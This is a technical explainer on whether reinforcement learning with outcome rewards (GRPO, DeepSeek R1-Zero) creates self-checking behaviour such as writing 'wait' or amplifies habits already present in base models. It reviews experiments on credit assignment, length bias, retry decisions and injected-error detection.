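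Before training R1, the model it released for general use, with reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on thousands of traces that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational first-person style. DeepSeek favored reasoning that included reflection and verification. Guo and colleagues caution that R1's vivid reasoning style mostly reflects these choices. A "wait" in an R1 trace may therefore come from imitation, so R1-Zero is the better test of what an outcome reward can do.

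### Comparing attempts at the same question

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older algorithm, PPO, usually trains a second network to predict from a partial trace how much reward the finished one will earn. Guo and colleagues point out that this is especially hard for long traces, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written so far. GRPO does without the second network. It samples a group of G attempts at the same question and grades each against the others:

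```
A_i = (r_i - mean(r_1, ..., r_G)) / std(r_1, ..., r_G)
```

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A_i is the attempt's advantage. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

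| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on the model, and so does a rare failure. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, observe that this concentrates learning on questions at the edge of the model's ability. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) notes that eight failures may still contain useful information about what went wrong, but the model doesn't learn from it.

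Training then adjusts the weights so that each token of an attempt becomes more likely in its context if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, as *DRACO* (2026) explains. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and it adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, based on the KL divergence that SCoRe also used.

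### How a recheck earns credit

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the earlier question about the cups, where a cup costs $145. In one attempt, it reasons correctly throughout. In another, it puts the price of a cup at $6,000, writes "wait", reworks the problem and arrives at $145. In the other six, it puts the price at $6,000 and stops.

In the trace that recovers, the word "wait" and the mistake before it both get +1.73, although the mistake did nothing to help. But the mistake also appears in the six failed traces, where it gets −0.58 each time, so its total is 1.73 − 3.46 = −1.73. Stopping at 6,000 appears only in the failed traces and totals −3.46, while rechecking 6,000 appears only in a successful one and totals +1.73. These sums are only a rough guide to how the probabilities change, but their signs are right. The next model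 is less likely to make the mistake, less likely to stop after making it, and more likely to go back over it, even though nobody labeled the recheck as useful.

This works by comparing traces, so the model must already recheck its work now and then. If none of the eight attempts had included a recheck, training would have had no rechecking to reinforce.

Mishra and colleagues show from the algebra that, with an outcome reward, GRPO can distinguish good attempts from bad ones but not which tokens made them good, so filler in a trace gets as much credit as the decisive step. If the model had written 145 immediately and then checked its work three times, all three checks would also have received +1.73. Correct attempts without the checks would receive the same, so the checks bring no advantage on average, but they can become more common by chance in a small sample. The reward also has no length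 penalty to discourage them.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, tested how much of this surplus a model could do without. They had a language model mark which steps of a trace the later steps relied on, and measured whether each step made the reference answer more probable. Steps that did well on both measures got a larger share of the advantage. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, this made reasoning 8% to 31% shorter than with GRPO across four benchmarks, while accuracy rose by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points. Most of the reduction apparently came from fewer steps and fewer dead ends, and little from terser wording. So GRPO had reinforced some reasoning that didn't help the model.

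*Know When to Stop* (2026) points out that a trace wastes computation when it drifts to a wrong answer, even if it later recovers. It proposes giving separate credit to each segment between changes of answer.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses an artificial task, identifying chains, that transformers (the type of network behind current language models) can solve only in several steps. It proves that rewarding only the final answer can lead a transformer to work this way, but only with the right training data. Several procedures earn a high reward on the task, and some are more efficient than others.

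### When trying again pays

Rechecking takes more than willingness to try again. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, describe a trace as a series of attempts, each followed by a decision to stop or to retry. Their model has three probabilities:

- p is the chance that an attempt is right.
- c is the chance that the model stops when the attempt is right.
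- w is the chance that the model retries when the attempt is wrong.

After any given attempt, the model stops with a right answer with probability pc. It retries with probability p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w, which puts it back where it started. Adding up the chances of stopping with a right answer after one attempt, two attempts, three and so on gives

```
accuracy = pc / (1 - p(1 - c) - (1 - p)w)
```

The table works this out for a model that gets 40% of its attempts right.

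| c | w | Accuracy | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 1.6 |

With c = w = 0.5, the model decides by the toss of a coin. It does twice the work and stays at 0.40, because it abandons right answers as readily as wrong ones. The formula becomes easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

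```
final odds = p / (1 - p)  ×  c / (1 - w)
```

Retrying multiplies a single attempt's odds of being right by c / (1 − w), where c is the chance of stopping on a right answer and 1 − w is the chance of stopping on a wrong one. If the model is no more likely to stop on a right answer than on a wrong one, retrying doesn't improve the odds, however often it writes "wait".

The same reasoning explains how an outcome reward can train the decision to stop or retry. In the row where accuracy is 0.56, a retry leads to a right answer 56% of the time. Retrying therefore earns 0.56 on average, while stopping earns 0 if the current attempt is wrong and 1 if it is right. The reward favours retrying wrong answers and keeping right ones, so over many traces it pushes both w and c up. This requires something inside the network that differs between right and wrong attempts. Without that, a model with p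 = 0.4 gains 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 by retrying its wrong answers and loses 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 by retrying its right ones, so an outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages blind retrying.

The formula assumes that the model can retry without limit and that each attempt is independent, with the same chance of success. Real traces have a length limit, and a model that can see its last attempt may well repeat the mistake. Questions also differ in difficulty. If p = 0.8 for half the questions and p = 0 for the other half, the average is still 0.4, but with c = 0.95 and w = 0.5 the accuracy is 0.44 instead of 0.56, because retrying doesn't help with questions the model can't solve.

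*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) makes a similar assumption about scaffolds that prompt for one revision after another. It uses two measures from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), the chance that a revision keeps a right answer and the chance that it corrects a wrong one. The theory treats both as constant from round to round, and reports evidence that they are, which makes it possible to predict accuracy after any number of rounds. On MATH, the model trained with SCoRe kept 97.7% of its right answers and fixed 14.5% of its wrong ones. At constant rates, its accuracy would climb from 60% to about 81% by the tenth attempt. But it soon levelled off, presumably because the model could not fix the answers that were still wrong by then.

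### The multiplication experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested their model on long multiplication. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small instruction-following model, to multiply four-digit numbers by five-digit numbers. One version imitated solutions that went straight to the answer. Another imitated traces that could contain several attempts, with errors explicitly identified and corrected. A third learned by GRPO, with eight attempts per problem. They then tested each version on multiplying a three-digit number by a number of three to nine digits, combinations absent from the training set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 problems of each size.

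| Training | 3×3 | 3×4 | 3×5 | 3×6 | 3×7 | 3×8 | 3×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 34 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Imitation without reflection | 75 | 32 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Imitation with reflection | 96 | 92 | 94 | 49 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 | 72 | 53 | 34 |

Imitating traces with reflection worked as well as reinforcement learning up to 3×5 but did much worse on larger problems. At 3×6, imitation scored 49% and reinforcement learning scored 90%. At 3×9, the scores were 0% and 34%. With 100 problems per size, these gaps are far too large to be chance.

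To explain the difference, the researchers estimated p from first attempts, and c and w from what the model did next. They counted a retry when a phrase such as "Let me recompute" led to a new solution. Both models nearly always stopped on a right answer. The model trained by reinforcement learning also retried 40% to 60% of its wrong answers, even on problems much longer than those in training. For the model trained by imitation, that share fell towards zero as the problems got longer, so it mostly repeated its first answer.

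These estimates fit the results quite well. For the 3×9 problems, Zhao and colleagues put p at a little under 0.2. With p = 0.2, c = 1 and w = 0.5, the formula gives 0.33, close to the 34% observed. This is not a strong test, since the estimates come from the same kind of outputs as the accuracy they predict. It mainly shows that later attempts succeeded about as often as first ones. That is plausible in multiplication, where a model that slips on one carry may get it right the next time, but less plausible when the model has misunderstood the problem. The analysis also left out traces that ran past the limit of 8,192 tokens, and in some of those the model may have kept retrying without success.

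Zhao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did better on unfamiliar problems mainly because it improved the decision whether to retry, but the 3×6 results suggest a larger role for better attempts. If the imitation model hardly ever retried at that size, its 49% accuracy was roughly p, the share of its attempts that were right. To reach 90% through better decisions alone, it would have had to reject about 89% of its wrong answers, and the model trained by reinforcement learning rejected only 40% to 60% of its own on hard problems. That model probably got more of its attempts right as well, which fits Zhao and colleagues' report that first attempts deteriorated faster in the imitation model. At 3×9, the imitation model may have had so few right attempts that no decision rule could have made it succeed.

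### Does the gradient argument explain the difference?

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of why reinforcement learning teaches the decision and imitation does not. It concerns gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the weights.

1. Under an outcome reward, the same advantage multiplies the gradient for an attempt and the gradient for the decision after it. Both get a push of comparable strength, which the paper calls balanced attribution.
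2. The KL penalty adds up over tokens. An attempt has hundreds of tokens and a decision counts as one, so the penalty holds the attempts close to the reference model and leaves the decisions freer to change.
3. Supervised fine-tuning resembles a KL penalty that pulls the model towards the example traces, with no reward to set against it. It therefore shapes the attempts and neglects the decisions.

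The paper describes a reward signal that singles out the component responsible, but a single number for the whole trace cannot do that, because it gives every step the same credit. Mishra and colleagues also derive this uniform credit and call it a failure of credit assignment. In the paper's 7 × 8 example, a trace gives a wrong answer, retries, gives the right one and stops. The reward strengthens the decisions to retry and to stop, but it slightly lowers the chance of a right attempt, because the trace also contained a wrong one.

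The comparison between reward and penalty also counts tokens inconsistently. It counts the KL penalty over each of the hundreds of tokens in an attempt but treats the attempt as one action for the reward, even though the advantage also applies to every token. Counting both per token shows that the effects of the reward and the penalty both grow with the length of the attempt.

Supervised fine-tuning is just as balanced, since the paper's equation for it gives every token a weight of one, whether the token belongs to an attempt or a decision. The paper argues that imitation still entangles the two because it implicitly divides by the model's own probability for each token. But that division comes from taking the gradient of a logarithm, and the gradient for reinforcement learning contains the same logarithm.

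The KL penalty was probably too weak to matter much anyway. In the 7 × 8 example, the reward pushes on the attempts with a strength of about 0.1, and the penalty at full strength pulls with about 0.19. The multiplication experiment multiplied the penalty by 0.001, which would reduce the pull to about 0.0002. Answers of 500 tokens, instead of the example's eight, would make the pull some sixty times larger, but still only about an eighth of the push, unless the model had drifted much further from its reference copy. The derivation also assumes that the penalty is part of the reward, as in PPO. Guo and colleagues explain that GRPO adds it directly to the training loss, and Zhao and colleagues' list of settings does the same. A run without any penalty would have been a useful test, but Zhao and colleagues report none.

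The argument leaves out what seems more important. Reinforcement learning makes failed traces less likely, so it directly discourages stopping on a wrong answer. Imitation only makes its examples more likely, including the wrong attempts that come before a correction, and cannot mark a decision as bad. Reinforcement learning also avoids the mismatch that Kumar and colleagues found between the mistakes in fixed examples and those the model currently makes.

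The multiplication experiment changed both of these things at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. In Kumar and colleagues' STaR runs, a model trained to imitate its own recent corrections still changed right answers to wrong ones. This suggests that practising on its own mistakes is not enough without a penalty for failure, although with only three rounds of training the examples were somewhat out of date. Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kang and others that varied the share of corrections in the example traces from none to all. The resulting models still fixed only about 4% to 6% of their wrong answers.

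### Why longer traces need not mean more reflection

As R1-Zero trained, its average trace grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and many people saw this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found another cause that can produce at least some of the growth. Standard GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by the number of tokens in it, so a wrong attempt of 2,000 tokens gets only a quarter of the penalty per token that a wrong attempt of 500 tokens gets. Training therefore favours long wrong answers, and it also favours short right ones, whose tokens each get a larger share of the credit. A model that keeps failing on hard questions can come to write longer and longer wrong answers without learning anything about checking.

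Dividing by the standard deviation creates a second bias. When nearly all the attempts at a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so the division inflates the advantages. Very easy and very hard questions therefore count for more than they otherwise would.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"). They compared it with the original on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, using MATH problems and a reward of 1 or 0. With both algorithms, traces lengthened at first as the reward rose. Once the reward began to level off, traces kept lengthening under the original but largely stopped under Dr. GRPO, which also gave much shorter wrong answers on the benchmarks, with similar accuracy. In another run, on a small Llama model with extra pretraining in mathematics, accuracy and length rose together under the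 original algorithm, which looks just like emerging reflection, but Dr. GRPO removed much of the increase in length.

Switching to PPO might not have avoided the problem. PPO's formula does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found the division in the code of all five popular open-source versions they examined. Several early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero relied on such code, so their growing traces are doubtful evidence too.

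It is less clear how much the bias affected R1-Zero itself. Guo and colleagues write the GRPO formula for whole attempts, with no division by length, but their code may have differed. The bias also could not explain all of the growth, because it favours short right answers and long wrong ones, and both kinds grew. Liu and colleagues compared answers from DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero to the same 500 MATH questions. Wrong answers had grown from about 1,040 characters to 8,210, and right ones from about 620 to 4,970, roughly eightfold in both cases. The right answers may have grown partly because R1-Zero solved harder questions, which take more working.

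DeepSeek's engineers also influenced the length of the traces. They capped traces at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the cap. Both accuracy and average length jumped then. A trace that hits the cap before giving an answer can't earn the accuracy reward, so the lower cap had presumably been limiting the longest attempts. Guo and colleagues also note that PPO can discourage long traces because it applies the KL penalty to each token within the reward, and that GRPO's version of the penalty avoids this.

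Even if the reward did cause longer responses, the added text could include more detailed working, repeated calculations or abandoned approaches, as well as checks. Token counts don't distinguish these, so to judge claims such as DeepSeek's report of an "aha moment", researchers have to look for reflection in the text and compare it with what the base model wrote.

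## Did reinforcement learning create the reflection, or did base models already have it?

An outcome reward can strengthen rechecking only if the model already rechecks its work occasionally. If a base model does so in one trace out of ten, reinforcement learning makes an existing behavior more common, but at one trace in a million, the result is hard to distinguish from a new behavior. Researchers have compared what models write before and after training to see which case is closer to the truth, and have traced one revision marker, "wait", to the stage of training where it first appears.

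### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* includes part of a trace in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero tries to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets a fourth-degree equation. It then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek's researchers called it an aha moment for themselves too. The excerpt ends as the model is about to square the equation a second time, as it had before, so it doesn't show whether starting again helped.

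DeepSeek also counted how often the model used ten words that three experts had chosen as suggesting reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count rose gradually during training to between five and seven times its starting level. But "wait" was nearly absent early on, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concluded that the model learns particular forms of reflection at particular points in training.

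These figures are weaker evidence than they look. DeepSeek did not adjust the counts for length, as Kou, Hou and colleagues note in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), and longer texts contain more of every word. The answers that Liu and colleagues compared grew about eightfold. If DeepSeek's traces did too, the ten words may have become no more frequent per page. "But" and "however" are also common in text that re-examines nothing. Length alone can't easily explain the rise of "wait" from almost nothing, but the spikes began around the time DeepSeek doubled the cap on trace length, and the higher cap may explain some of them.

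### What each account predicts

If reinforcement learning created reflection, base models should show none, even in a large sample with a suitable prompt. Training should also produce reflection in many different base models, because the reward is the same for all of them.

If reinforcement learning amplified reflection, base models should already show some. A base model that reflects more should gain more from training, one that never reflects should still not reflect afterward, and adding a few examples of reflection before training should make a big difference. The wording should also resemble the text the model was trained on earlier, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the model writes "wait" or "let me double-check".

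### Base models that already reflect

Soon after R1-Zero came out, Liu, Chen and colleagues challenged DeepSeek's report in a blog post, *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They gave 500 MATH questions to base models from five families and sampled eight responses to each question at a range of temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is). Models from every family except Llama 3 already wrote phrases that suggest reflection. They argued that the "aha moment" happens at "epoch 0", before any reinforcement learning.

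None of those models was the base of R1-Zero, so the objection was still indirect. In their later paper, Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base itself on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's template, and it reflected too. In an answer about Pascal's triangle, it wrote, "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it suspected an error and went back to the conditions of the problem. A third example contains the word "Aha!", but there the model is noticing a useful identity, not re-examining earlier work. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base on the same questions, as both accounts would predict.

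DeepSeek's description of the base model's training data makes these findings unsurprising. According to an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, the data included a lot of mathematics and code, and so much written-out reasoning. Some web pages in the data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose. The data ended in July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so the base model can't have learned reflection from o1's answers. It could still have learned it from people, who also write "wait" and "let me check that". The appendix describes reinforcement learning as picking out and improving good solutions among those the base model can already produce. That description is much closer to amplification than the main text's description of the training run as "self-evolution".

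In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at the company Essential AI tested models for the ability to reflect, regardless of the words the models used. They planted errors in chains of thought and checked whether a model that continued from there could still reach the right answer. They repeated the test on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in pretraining. The ability appeared early and improved steadily. OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, showed it on all six of their tasks after pretraining on four trillion tokens.

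Recovering from a planted error is not quite the same as deciding to check one's own work, because a model may ignore the bad line and recompute the result without noticing a fault. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that error correction starts with reinforcement learning. Word counts may also reveal little about this ability, since Kou and colleagues found that the OLMo-2-7B base model writes "wait" only 0.16 times per thousand tokens.

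### Why the counts seem to conflict

DeepSeek reports that "wait" was nearly absent early in training, while Liu and colleagues report that the same base model already reflects. Both can be right, because they counted different words. DeepSeek's list includes "wait", but Liu and colleagues excluded it and "try again" because base models often ramble, which makes such words weak evidence of reflection. They searched for fifteen stricter terms, such as "recheck", "re-evaluate" and "think again".

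Different families also tend to use different phrases. Qwen2.5 models often write "double-check" and "re-examine", while DeepSeek's models never wrote "re-examine" in this test. The paper found "think again" in answers from a Llama model, although the earlier blog post had found no reflection in that family. A short list of phrases that suits one family can therefore make another look as if it never reflects.

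Even strict keyword lists produce false positives. One model wrote "increase k and check again" as part of a routine search through values of k, without re-examining any earlier work. Liu and colleagues therefore also asked GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to judge each response, and counted reflection only when both methods agreed. GPT-4o-mini also mistook routine search for reflection, labelling one response as reflective because the model being tested had tried 496, found that it was not a multiple of 3, and moved on to 492.

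A language model judge can even get the direction of a trend wrong. Kou and colleagues had a panel of ten annotators label 60 sentences, some from the base version of OLMo-3 (the successor to OLMo-2) and some from late in its reinforcement learning. By the panel's labels, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one language model's labels, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because the model marked revisions in the base model's text that the panel did not. A second model's figures, 1.5% and 12.9%, were much closer to the panel's. Sixty sentences are too few to estimate the size of the rise precisely, but the disagreement is enough to cast doubt on studies that rely on a single unvalidated judge.

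A base model's behavior also depends on the prompt template. Without one, DeepSeek-V3-Base seldom answers questions, and a model that doesn't attempt a problem has little to recheck. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of a set of MATH problems with no template, 50.6% with Qwen's own and none with R1-Zero's. Reflection varies with the prompt too. The OLMo-3 base model writes "wait" about five times per thousand tokens on MATH problems, but only 0.03 times on science questions that follow five worked examples, presumably because it copies the examples' style.

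Sampling also affects how much reflection a study finds. In one comparison, Liu and colleagues counted a question as showing reflection if any of eight responses did. If 5% of responses contain reflection, about 34% of questions will pass that test, so the result can't be compared with DeepSeek's count of words over time. Temperature has a large effect too. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 12.4 times per thousand tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6. At 0.6, 29% of its responses reached the length limit, so part of the higher figure may come from the model getting stuck repeating itself.

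### Why Qwen gained more than Llama

If reinforcement learning amplifies what a base model already does, the same training should produce different results on different base models. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). They gave two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. Qwen ended at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

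They suspected that four habits explained the difference: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen already checked and backtracked to some extent, while Llama rarely did. So they fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that displayed these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, this version of Llama matched or overtook Qwen.

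In the control conditions, examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, so Llama was not simply learning how to solve the puzzle. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless text did not help, which rules out length alone as the explanation. Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for the same habits, which also let it improve about as much as Qwen had.

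When the examples displayed all four habits, reinforcement learning increased checking and backtracking, while the other two declined. That makes sense in Countdown, where a player tries combinations and discards those that miss the target. Another habit might have survived in a different task. The experiment covers only two small models and one puzzle, and a language model identified the habits. But because it deliberately changed the models' starting point, it is better evidence about causes than any count of words in the output of finished models.

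### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. They sampled answers to MATH problems from 120 models and counted the word in all its spellings. They treated it as nearly absent below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. The table groups the models by how their developers trained them and gives their rates after training.

| Training route | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
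|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 zero-RL runs started from nine bases in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In 17 of them, "wait" remained almost absent while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points. For example, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and its output contained "wait" four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens. In three runs that Kou and colleagues trained themselves, no other opening such as "hmm" or "let me check" replaced it. "However" was almost the only word on their list that opened sentences.

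To avoid picking convenient cases, they set the rule for counting a run against their claim before they evaluated the released models. After some of those models scored far below their developers' figures, they also excluded runs whose published accuracy they could not roughly reproduce. If the excluded runs were counted, 22 of 23 runs would lack the word.

The size of the accuracy gains depends on the template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the base model in three of the runs, and its starting accuracy is 16.9%, 35.8% or 43.0% depending on the set-up, so some of the improvement must come from learning to answer in the expected form. The runs show that models can improve a great deal without writing "wait", but not that these models learned to reason much better without checking.

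OLMo-3's developers released checkpoints from every stage of training, which show when the model began to write "wait" often. During the main phase of pretraining, it wrote the word at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens. The rate was 4.03 after mid-training, a later phase on a smaller, selected mixture of data, which for OLMo-3 included reasoning traces. The word therefore became common during mid-training, but the checkpoints don't show which documents were responsible, and changes in the mixture other than the reasoning traces may have contributed.

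Even here, counting "wait" is only a rough measure of reflection. Annotators examined 27 uses of the word from after mid-training and judged 15 reflective, compared with 2 of 27 from before. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B was trained on reasoning traces but wrote "wait" only 0.2 times per thousand tokens. It opened sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, so a search for "wait" would miss most of any reflection it does.

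The difference between word and behaviour also explains how Kou and colleagues' results can be consistent with those of Liu and colleagues. The Qwen2.5 base models hardly ever write "wait", but they often write "double-check" or "re-evaluate". A zero-RL run from such a base could make checking more common without ever producing "wait", the best-known revision marker.

### The exception

One zero-RL run did make the model use "wait" more often. The base model for General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per thousand tokens. Most uses began a genuine correction, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The trained model's rate stayed between 0.14 and 0.37 per thousand tokens under other sampling settings.

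Kou and colleagues suggest that "wait" was latent in this base model because Qwen3's developers had included a pretraining stage rich in science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. Their own run from the same base gives this some support. The rate of "wait" rose from 0.02 to 0.08 in the first 200 steps and then fell back to 0.03, so the model could produce the word, but that training recipe did not sustain its use. However, nobody outside the company can check whether the pretraining data contained reasoning traces, and for now the other run from this base is the best case for reinforcement learning producing "wait" almost from scratch.

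One occurrence in 434,190 tokens is rare, but a training run that generated 400 million tokens at that rate would contain about 900, and each could be rewarded if its trace ended in a right answer. A sample with no reflection is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning had none to reinforce. In most of the other 17 runs, "wait" must also have appeared occasionally without being rewarded enough to spread.

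### How training changes an inherited word

When the base model already used "wait", reinforcement learning made the word more or less frequent depending on the training recipe. In OLMo-3's zero-RL run, its rate rose from 4.9 per thousand tokens to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900 and ended at 12.4. In Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, it rose from 4.95 to 6.62. But when Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with GRPO and no KL penalty, the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value, while in the developers' run it was 1.58 times its starting value at the same step. With a small KL penalty, the rate hardly changed on one measure and rose slightly on another.

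The style of reflection changed along with its frequency. On one problem, the OLMo-3 base model wrote "wait" 10 times, including in "Wait, is that correct?" The final model wrote it 36 times in a trace only somewhat longer, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", which restates a value that was never in doubt.

Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "Wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 short, correct traces containing sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, it never used the word in more than three million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

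Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward, which would have favoured shorter responses during training. Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and "wait" disappeared again. They conclude that training penalised the word itself and not just long responses. That may be too strong, since 23% of the responses still hit the higher limit, and in a separate check between 15% and 20% of the fine-tuned model's responses were stuck in loops. If traces full of "wait" were the most likely to run on and fail, training would have made the word less common because it appeared in failed responses.

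Either way, the erasure is consistent with an outcome reward, which apparently preserves an inherited habit only if it helps the model reach correct answers. The examples taught the model to open sentences with "wait", but short, correct solutions offer little practice in catching mistakes. Gandhi and colleagues had primed Llama with checking and backtracking that were of some use in solving problems, and training kept those behaviors.

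### The injected-error test

Kou and colleagues tested whether a model that writes "wait" more often also notices more errors. They took partial solutions with correct steps and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. In the problem about the cups, the copy might give 6 × 6,000 as 35,000. The model continued both versions, and the researchers recorded whether a revision marker appeared within two sentences. A marker after an error is a hit, and one after correct steps is a false alarm.

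They summarised the results with two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a faint signal:

```
d' = z(hit rate) - z(false-alarm rate)
c  = -1/2 · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]
```

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. Sensitivity, d', is zero if markers are equally common after errors and correct steps, and it grows as the two rates separate. The criterion, c, measures how readily the model writes markers, and a lower value means more of them after both errors and correct steps.

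The table compares the OLMo-3 base with the final model from its zero-RL run. The hit rates for "any revision marker" are calculated from the other figures in those rows.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait", base | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| "Wait", after training | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |
| Any revision marker, base | 57% | 34.7% | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Any revision marker, after training | 78% | 37.8% | 1.09 | −0.24 |

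The base model already wrote markers such as "wait" more often after errors than after correct steps. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to write a marker even when nothing was wrong, but it also widened the gap considerably. Kou and colleagues had predicted the opposite before the test. They expected "wait" to lose its connection to errors as it became more common, much as "going to" lost its connection to travel when English speakers began using it for the future.

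Half of the partial solutions in the test contain an error, far more than in ordinary reasoning. If only one step in twenty were wrong, then at these rates about 11% of the base model's uses of "wait" would follow an error, and about 13% of the trained model's. Most would still follow a correct step, so a reader can't treat "wait" as a reliable sign of a mistake, even in a model whose markers have become much more sensitive to mistakes.

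The improvement may also be specific to this run. When OLMo-3's developers applied reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, d' rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter model but fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Those models had already learned from polished examples, so they may have had less to gain. The test covers only planted arithmetic errors, and it measures whether a marker appears, not whether the model then fixes the error.

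Even so, the result complicates the idea of amplification. If training had only made the model write "wait" more often everywhere, c would have fallen and d' would have stayed the same. The rise in d' suggests that training also made the model better at choosing when to write it.

### Ring-Zero and the question of scale

Kou and colleagues ran zero-RL only on models with at most 32 billion parameters, whereas R1-Zero had 671 billion. Perhaps larger models can learn to reflect during RL, even if smaller ones have to start with that ability. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) make roughly this claim in *Ring-Zero* for a trillion-parameter model, which they trained using zero-RL with the same two kinds of reward as DeepSeek. They report that self-verification emerged spontaneously, as did several other behaviours, including a tendency to rush to a guess when the length limit seemed near.

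Tang and colleagues had to add a specially designed reward to get the smaller model to verify its work and structure its answers. A 104-billion-parameter model from the same family did both without that reward. This suggests that scale matters, but they don't show how often either model checked its work.

They present a single trace of self-verification, in which the model calculates how much liquid a horizontal cylindrical tank holds when filled to a depth of 2 feet. The model finds the volume by integration, compares it with a standard formula, substitutes the numbers, then writes "wait" and reviews the integral again. The results agree, and the answer is right. The trace is a good example of checking, but it can't show that the checking was new. As Kou and colleagues point out, the paper gives no rate of self-verification for the base model, which may already have written similar checks.

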